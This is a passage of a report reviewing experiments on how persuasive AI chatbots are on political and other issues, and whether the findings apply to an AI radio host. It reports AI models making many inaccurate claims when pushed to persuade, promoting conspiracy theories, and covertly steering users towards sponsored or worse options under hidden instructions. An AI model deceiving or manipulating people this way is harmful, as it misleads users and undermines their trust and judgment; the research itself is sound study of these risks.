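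Instead of having a conversation, some participants read a static message, which was a 200-word argument written by the same model. GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the static messages moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 = 7.2 and 3.60 ÷ 0.52 = 6.9).

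Conversation clearly helped, but a text that takes about a minute to read had roughly two-thirds as much effect. Seven points is also far more than the 0.8 to 2.3 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for campaign advertisements. That comparison favors AI, though, because the advertisements were meant to change votes, while the AI messages argued for a single policy that many readers had probably never thought much about.

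### What made some models more persuasive

Larger models were only somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinion by a further 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.50 points, apparently because they had different post-training, which is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

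The team also tried its own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of the open-source models tested by an average of 2.32 points. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training models on the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations did not make them more persuasive.

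The researchers' instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. They gave each model one of eight prompts, with strategies that included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values and asking about the participant's views before arguing. The most effective prompt asked for facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that asked only for the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than having no strategy.

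Giving some models the participant's age, gender, politics and reasons for their initial opinion made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added as much as a point. A broadcaster would therefore lose very little persuasive power by sending everyone the same argument.

Combining the most effective model, prompt and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

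### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models were often less truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

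False claims seem to be a side effect of this style of argument, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

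### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a presidential candidate are usually firmer than opinions about a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, describes experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment involved more than 2,300 people two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after roughly six minutes of conversation, an AI supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Donald Trump had moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.

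According to Waldron, the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbots had a larger effect in the other two countries, moving opposition voters by about 10 points in 2025 experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came from a conversation about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

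This pattern fits Klapper's view that persuasion works best when an audience has no settled opinion. By late 2024 most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, but probably few people in Massachusetts had a long-standing opinion on psychedelics.

Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the chatbots were told to stay truthful. An AI host could therefore mislead listeners more on some topics than on others, even if its operator had asked it to be accurate about everything.

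### AI against debaters and canvassers

A 2025 meta-analysis of seven early studies found that AI was, on average, about as persuasive as people (cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). But many of the human persuaders in such studies were survey-takers with no particular skill at arguing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. They paired 4,055 British participants with either an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten policies. Participants did not know which they had, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue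 best, and the most persuasive could win £1,000.

This table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with a control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
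| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament's top performers were the best of 1,154 contestants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, no individual persuader was reliably better than AI. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of those people would have changed their answer anyway, so these percentages are not persuasion rates.

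Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they studied the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they used 54% more factual claims but were only about a point more persuasive, and that gain could be due to chance. The drop in the AI's lead from 4.6 to 4.1 points understates their progress because the two figures come from different comparisons. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

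### Holding AI to human speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length.

Controlling the length was awkward because the models didn't reliably follow word limits. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

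Target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

E is the average length the researchers wanted, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose the researchers wanted an average of 51 words, and the AI had averaged 57 halfway through. The next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

Under these limits the AI lost 4.2 points of persuasiveness and tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, though it could plausibly be up to about 1.7 points in either direction. The AI's advantage over the best humans therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time, not from better judgement about what to say. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it does not show which mattered more. Either limit could handicap AI that speaks aloud, since listeners can't take in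 294 spoken words in a second.

### Claim density

In both studies, claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation or message, appears to be the main reason AI persuades. For example, "The scheme cut unemployment by 3% in Leeds" is checkable, while "we owe it to our children" is not. In the contest with the debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

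Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims against the average shift in opinion for 13 sets of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was about a point and could have been due to chance. Participants who talked to the slowed AI also felt they had learned less and found its arguments weaker. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

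Correlations across 13 averages can mislead, because a persuader who makes more claims probably differs in other ways too. But experiments also support the link. In the 2025 study, some models were randomly assigned an instruction to use facts, which raised both their claim density and their persuasiveness. Lin and colleagues prevented a chatbot from using facts, which made it much less persuasive.

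Extra claims probably have diminishing returns. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 should have reduced the slowed AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2.

The reason the number of claims matters is less clear. Each claim may persuade a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The first two effects could build up over months of an AI host's broadcasts, but the third probably depends on hearing many claims close together.

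Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. If listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones, an AI host's accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and run it.

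### How much of the effect lasts

Researchers have followed up with some participants weeks or months later. In the first 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The contest with the debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up. In it, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had therefore shrunk to 1.5 points.

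The effect probably faded quickly at first and then more slowly. About 14% of it remained at the follow-up, whereas only 1% would have remained after five months if it had shrunk by 60% every month. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points is modest against the benchmarks of 1 and 5 points, but surprisingly large for one 14-minute conversation with a stranger most of a year earlier. A regular host could return to the subject many times in that period, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

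### Petitions and donations

Changing what people think may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and actions. They recruited 14,779 British adults and used AI to promote eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

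Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but that effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

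The approaches that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act also worked well.

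These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which would make a real link between attitudes and action hard to detect. But other results also suggest that attitudes and action change in different ways. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did.

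Many of an AI host's listeners would probably already agree with it, so studies of attitudes would find little effect on them. If the petition results carry over to AI hosts, the host could still persuade many of these listeners to act on their views.

AI also outdid professionals at raising money. In the last experiment of the contest with human experts, 18 canvassers and an AI model each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with canvassers or AI had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

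The canvassers had to type their messages to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better face to face, or with people who already know and trust them. An AI host with a loyal audience could have some of that familiarity and trust.

### Promoting conspiracy theories and correcting them

The same technique can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then had an AI argue either for or against it. The study had no control group because earlier experiments with this design had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated.

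The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version was almost as effective at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 11.9 points. On average, then, the AI was not clearly better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. But arguments against a theory more often produced large changes, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.

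Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and the AI remained about as good at debunking. The rise was smaller partly because the AI sometimes argued against the theory despite being told to promote it. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing facts that suggested a false conclusion. This works like partisan coverage filtering and is just as hard for fact-checkers to catch.

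The results also varied between developers. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when asked to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. How readily an AI host misleads people might therefore depend a lot on which model it runs on.

Costello and colleagues then told participants that the AI had misled them and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring evidence that AI-induced beliefs can be corrected, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came straight after the false claims and addressed each one, and the researchers admitted the deception. A listener misled by a host may never hear a correction, or may hear it months later from a source they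 distrust.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. When participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory, the proportion willing to share one in favour of it fell by 23.9 points after the AI argued against it. The proportion rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and that rise could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share something that might be false. If so, false beliefs from an AI host may spread less readily between friends than the influence of RTLM's broadcasts seems to have spread between villages.

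### Paid attention, weak opinions and the wish to please

Participants in the British experiments were paid, which probably made them more attentive than a normal audience. In the 2025 study they could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that participants found the conversations engaging. It is good evidence that people will continue a political discussion with AI once they have started, but not that they would start one unpaid. The researchers call this a critical bottleneck, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI's advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab. An AI host might reach people more easily, because they could tune in for music or games and hear about politics along the way.

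Another objection is that the experiments tested opinions that are easy to change. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support for the first 2025 experiment so that opinions could move either way. The debaters in the 2026 study picked policies they expected to argue well, which may have helped the AI too, and Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure. However, participants in the 2025 study who initially disagreed with a statement moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. But people can disagree with a policy without caring about it, and opponents have further to move. The American election is the best test of firm opinions, and the shifts there were 1.5 and 3.9 points.

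Finally, participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness or careless answering would not produce an effect that lasts for months. This is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but politeness could still explain some of the 11 points that faded. The wish to please also does not easily explain why AI was more persuasive than humans, because participants did not know which they were talking to.

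Costello and colleagues cite evidence that answers meant to please researchers are not a serious problem in online experiments. They add that people who wanted to please would have changed their social media posts as readily as their stated beliefs, but participants did not do so when the AI promoted a conspiracy theory. However, someone might move a slider to please a researcher but hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in front of friends. The petitions are harder to dismiss, because people gave their real names and email addresses to campaigns that would keep contacting them.

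## Whether the results carry over from conversation to broadcast

In nearly all of these experiments, people typed messages to an AI that could answer them. An AI host mostly speaks, and most of its audience can't reply, so it may be less persuasive than the AI in the experiments.

### How much a host can say

The easiest difference to check is the number of words. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models wrote 294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. A host speaking at 150 words a minute, which seems a reasonable pace for radio, would say 2,100 words in the same time.

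An AI host can therefore say as much as the chatbots wrote, but so can a human presenter. The coached debaters typed about 59 words per message over 4.7 turns. That is fewer than 300 words, about a seventh of what the AI wrote. Speaking would have removed that handicap. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, so on air it would probably have little or no advantage over a human with an equally well-researched script.

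AI would keep its advantage in preparation in broadcasting. The debaters spent about eight hours on research before their first contest. An AI host could write a new 14-minute argument for every hour of the day, and a station with human presenters would need a team of researchers to do the same.

A host may not need 2,000 words. The slowed AI wrote only about 350 words per conversation, which a host can say in less than two and a half minutes. It still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted AI.

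Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of counterarguments. Live speech doesn't give listeners much time to think either, although they can change the station.

### What a host loses when nobody can reply

In their earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 200-word static messages had about two-thirds of the effect of conversations. That comparison probably overstates how much persuasive effect a host loses by not hearing the audience's replies. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more argument than the messages, so some of their advantage may have come from length alone.

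In Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), talking with an AI was no more persuasive than reading a single basic argument. This result was unexpected under the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion. The model predicts more durable change when people think hard about a topic, for example by asking questions or defending their views, as PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) explains. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were large enough to detect fairly small differences, so conversation probably does help, but perhaps by less than the missing third suggests.

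A broadcast host can't listen to its audience, but this may matter less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Santoro and colleagues in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. It is harder for a host to make up for being unable to hear and answer each person's objections. Someone who wonders how the government would pay for a policy can ask a chatbot, whereas a host has to guess that listeners have that question. It can guess the common objections but will leave unusual ones unanswered.

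Inattention is probably a bigger problem. People who are half listening will miss some of the claims that seem to account for most of the persuasion. The effect of what they do take in may also fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues note that changes of opinion tend to be less durable when people have not evaluated the arguments thoroughly, although in their own study the AI's effect faded no faster than that of the human persuaders.

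### AI on the telephone

AI can also change political opinions by speaking. In *The Sound of Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026), Ethan Busby and colleagues had AI agents talk by telephone with about 4,300 American adults. After participants answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor, half discussed defence with the AI and the other half discussed aid (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

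The calls lasted only two or three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век. Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices spoke it. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. On average, people moved towards the AI's side, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

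The experiment mainly tested whether male voices are more persuasive, and overall they were not. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to persuasion than men. Busby and colleagues also found that female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. That penalty was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. A company choosing a voice for an AI host probably can't gain much political influence by making it male.

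Everyone in the experiment talked by telephone, so it can't show whether speech is more or less persuasive than text. But it is evidence that spoken AI can persuade people without a long conversation. At 150 words a minute, two speakers exchange at most 450 words in three minutes, about the length of a radio news item.

### Text, voice and video

Experiments that compare text with other media have had mixed results. *Future You* (2025) tested text, voice and avatar versions of an AI that plays the user's future self. All three made people more hopeful, by 0.33 to 0.37 points on the study's scale, and neither the voice nor the avatar had a clear advantage. However, the AI discussed personal goals and did not argue for a policy.

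In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. People who talked with any of the avatars for at least five minutes then chose more sustainable products in a simulated shop than people who had used the chatbot. Only the beluga, which described how the Arctic was changing around its family, improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation.

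The avatars' advantage over the chatbot was almost exactly the same as their advantage over no conversation at all, so typing to the chatbot apparently had almost no effect on what people chose. The chatbots in the political experiments had much larger effects, and the instructions may explain the difference. In this experiment, the avatars and the chatbot could bring up one comparison between packaging types, but otherwise gave figures only when asked. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a voice and a face would add much to an argument full of facts.

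About two months later, the beluga group still chose more sustainable products than the control group. A memorable persona might therefore have a lasting effect, but only half of the participants came back, the study included another session in between, and the beluga did not do significantly better than the other avatars.

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues found that people considered political video more believable than text, but that video was only slightly better at changing their attitudes and intentions. Giving an AI host a face might therefore help it more in convincing viewers of what happened at a protest than in changing their minds about whether the protesters were right.

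Sounding artificial may not make a host much less persuasive either. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports a study in which 4,100 people heard scam calls made with six leading AI voice models. People struggled to tell the AI voices from human callers, and the better models were as effective as humans in many of the tests. The best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not they thought it was an AI. But a host trying to change political beliefs needs a more lasting effect than a scammer, who needs only one hasty decision.

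### AI messages that people only read or hear

Some experiments have tested AI messages without any conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three of them, with 4,829 participants. Messages written by AI changed more minds than a neutral text, even on divisive policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. They were about as persuasive as messages by ordinary people, whereas in the later contest with human experts, AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points. Better models may explain some of that difference, but it also fits the idea that AI's advantage comes largely from how much more it can write during a conversation.

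Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured a larger shift on less familiar subjects. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors. After reading one message, 1,601 Americans raised their support for its policy by an average of 9.74 points. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, so this figure may overstate the effect.

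There is less evidence about one-way messages in an AI voice. Grow Progress' *Case Study* compares four voice-overs for the same advertisement about drug prices. An AI male voice and a human female voice each raised support for Democratic candidates by 9 points, a human male voice by 7, and an AI female voice by only 1. These are a vendor's own figures. The weak result for the AI female voice may reflect that particular voice, since the study used only one, and the telephone experiment, with 14 voices, found no overall difference between male and female ones.

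*GenPod* (2024) tested AI-generated news podcasts, which are closer to what an AI host broadcasts. Podcasts that framed the news constructively reduced listeners' negative emotions more than those that did not. An AI host's framing can apparently change its audience's mood, but the TikTok experiment with political science students showed that mood can change while opinions stay the same.

### Whether it helps to say that AI made the message

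Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have proposed or passed rules that require labels on AI-generated content. Gallegos and colleagues tested how such labels affect persuasion. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed persuasion by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the true difference was probably less than 2 points either way.

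The labels called the AI an expert, which may have made it seem more trustworthy than a plain label would have. Older people were an exception and were about 3 points less persuaded by a message labelled as AI than by the same message labelled as human. That could matter to radio stations with older listeners.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*. In conversation, too, it may not matter much whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which facts from an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs even among those who thought a human was supplying them.

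Labeling an AI host as AI could reduce its persuasiveness more than labeling a written argument would. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on logic and evidence, which people may find credible from any source. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI messages are meant to sound human, as an AI host's usually are.

A label might also shrink the audience without weakening the message. In most experiments people have to read or hear the message, so those who disapprove of AI have little chance to avoid it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that people in the United States and Britain judged political campaigns more harshly for contacting voters through AI. A radio listener who feels that way can turn the programme off.

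Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them works better than labeling content as AI-written. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short notice saying that AI models may have prompts telling them to persuade or manipulate people, and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in people's views by 48%, or about 2 points on average. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for did not significantly add to the protection. The notice didn't noticeably reduce people's trust in AI generally, so it seems to have made them wary of persuasion in particular.

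These participants read the warning just before a single conversation. A radio listener may tune in after the warning, or hear it every morning until they stop noticing it. A station could repeat it before each political segment, but a host trying to persuade listeners would have little reason to do that.

### Two AI hosts in conversation

An AI host that can't answer its listeners could still answer a co-host who raises their objections. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a similar arrangement with 480 people in Japan. Each person joined a text chat in which an AI argued for healthier eating. In most of the chats, a second AI named Yuu joined as a fellow listener and at first expressed doubts. Yuu was either persuaded in the third of five turns or remained unconvinced.

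People changed their attitudes more when Yuu was persuaded. Among those who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, the difference was 0.625 points on a five-point scale, or about 16 points out of 100. Their own acceptance of the argument also jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in.

This mainly shows that a sceptic who stays unconvinced makes an audience harder to persuade. An unconvinced Yuu reduced attitude change by 0.358 points compared with a persuader working alone, which accounts for more than half of the 0.625-point difference. The remaining difference of about 0.27 points, between a persuaded Yuu and no Yuu, was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that two AI hosts are more persuasive than one.

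Chatting with Yuu beforehand also seems to have mattered. When Yuu was persuaded, people who had first talked with it for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning changed their attitudes by 0.425 points more than people who had not. Listeners who have known a co-host for months might also be more inclined to follow when it changes its mind, although they would have got to know it by listening rather than by talking with it.

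The procedure may have affected the result, because participants practised judging whether an AI had accepted someone's argument before the chat and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also took part in the conversation, whereas a radio audience only overhears it. Sasaki and Inaba cite an earlier study by Kaneko and colleagues in which watching one robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. They also cite Fujiwara and colleagues, who found that adding persuaders on the same side made people feel alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

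If these results carry over to radio, two AI hosts who agree about everything could be less persuasive than a pair in which one slowly wins over the other. A company that runs both hosts can script this every week and choose which objections the doubter raises. A human co-host is harder to script, since someone like GeeGee Guzman could remain unconvinced by Coyotec on air.

### When listeners can talk back privately

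A private chat with the AI host would restore much of what the broadcast lacks. The AI could answer each person's objections, and it would regain its speed advantage if the chat were typed. It wouldn't regain that advantage by telephone, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud and most callers would interrupt long before the end.

Private chats would also reach far fewer people than the programme. If one listener in twenty talked with the host, and the conversation added 4 points to the broadcast's effect on that listener, the average shift across the whole audience would rise by only 0.2 points. Campaigns that use chatbots face the same problem. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently easier to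 expand. A popular host would have the advantage of an existing audience to invite to chat.

People who accept the invitation may not want to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 SD, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 SD. Kalla points out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A host has a better chance of starting one, because a listener who has just heard the host argue for a rent freeze may get in touch to disagree.

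The host would also be harder to check in private conversations. Anyone can record a broadcast and compare it with the facts, or with what the host said last month. In private, the host could tell a tenant that the rent freeze will last and a landlord that it won't, and neither would know about the contradiction unless they talked to each other.

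## Experiments with AI in everyday use

Most people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue with an AI. In everyday life, people usually open a chatbot for help with something like an email or a recipe, and those who tune in to an AI host may only want music. A few researchers have followed people through weeks of more ordinary contact with AI, or have advertised political chats to the public and counted how many took part.

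### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In a preregistered field experiment published in November 2026, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

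Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points. If the SD were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the two shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The stealth shift is marginal on this report's scale, and the overt one would be substantial if it lasted.

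The smaller figure is also uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to about 0.09 SD between two groups, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The true effect of stealth persuasion could be zero or around 0.1 SD, but is very unlikely to be close to 0.36 SD.

The comparison probably favors the overt conversation, which took place at the end of the eight weeks, when some of the stealth chatbot's arguments were already weeks old. If the overt conversation's effect faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 SD after one month and 0.05 SD after five to ten months. Even then, it might be as large as the effect of eight weeks with the stealth chatbot.

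### Weak arguments or few openings

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone who received the stealth chatbot, presumably including people who never mentioned the policy. It therefore measures the effect of being given the chatbot, whether or not it tried to persuade them. Suppose the policy came up for one person in ten, and the chatbot had no effect on the others. The effect on the people who raised it would then be 0.034 ÷ 0.10, or 0.34 SD, almost as large as that of the overt conversation. If the policy came up for everyone, the average effect of discussing it with the stealth chatbot was only 0.034 SD.

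Eight weeks of chatbot use changed little, whether because the chatbot was unpersuasive or because it had few openings to raise the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI poses to democracies. The reason for the small effect hardly matters for worries about chatbots, but it matters a lot for an AI host, which can raise the policy at any time. If the chatbot mainly lacked openings, the experiment provides little evidence of how persuasive a host would be.

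Hidden persuasion has worked well in experiments where every conversation gave the AI a chance to persuade. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people asked an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option increased people's preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful.

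Shopping experiments have found similar effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the AI nearly tripled the rate at which people chose a sponsored book.

People choosing an e-book or a fitness tracker want a recommendation and often have no firm preference, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against opinions that people already held. These results therefore do not prove that Kalla's chatbot lacked only openings. The contrast suggests that an AI host could more easily steer listeners towards a sponsor's product, or an opinion on something they had never considered, than away from their existing political views.

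Openness is unlikely to explain why the overt conversation did so much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's aim and showed its instructions word for word. Disclosing the aim made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment covered 60 British policy positions, and the pattern was the same whether people seemed easy or hard to persuade on an issue. The overt conversation in Kalla's experiment probably succeeded despite being open, because it stayed on one subject throughout and could fit in many more arguments.

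### A host that chooses its subjects

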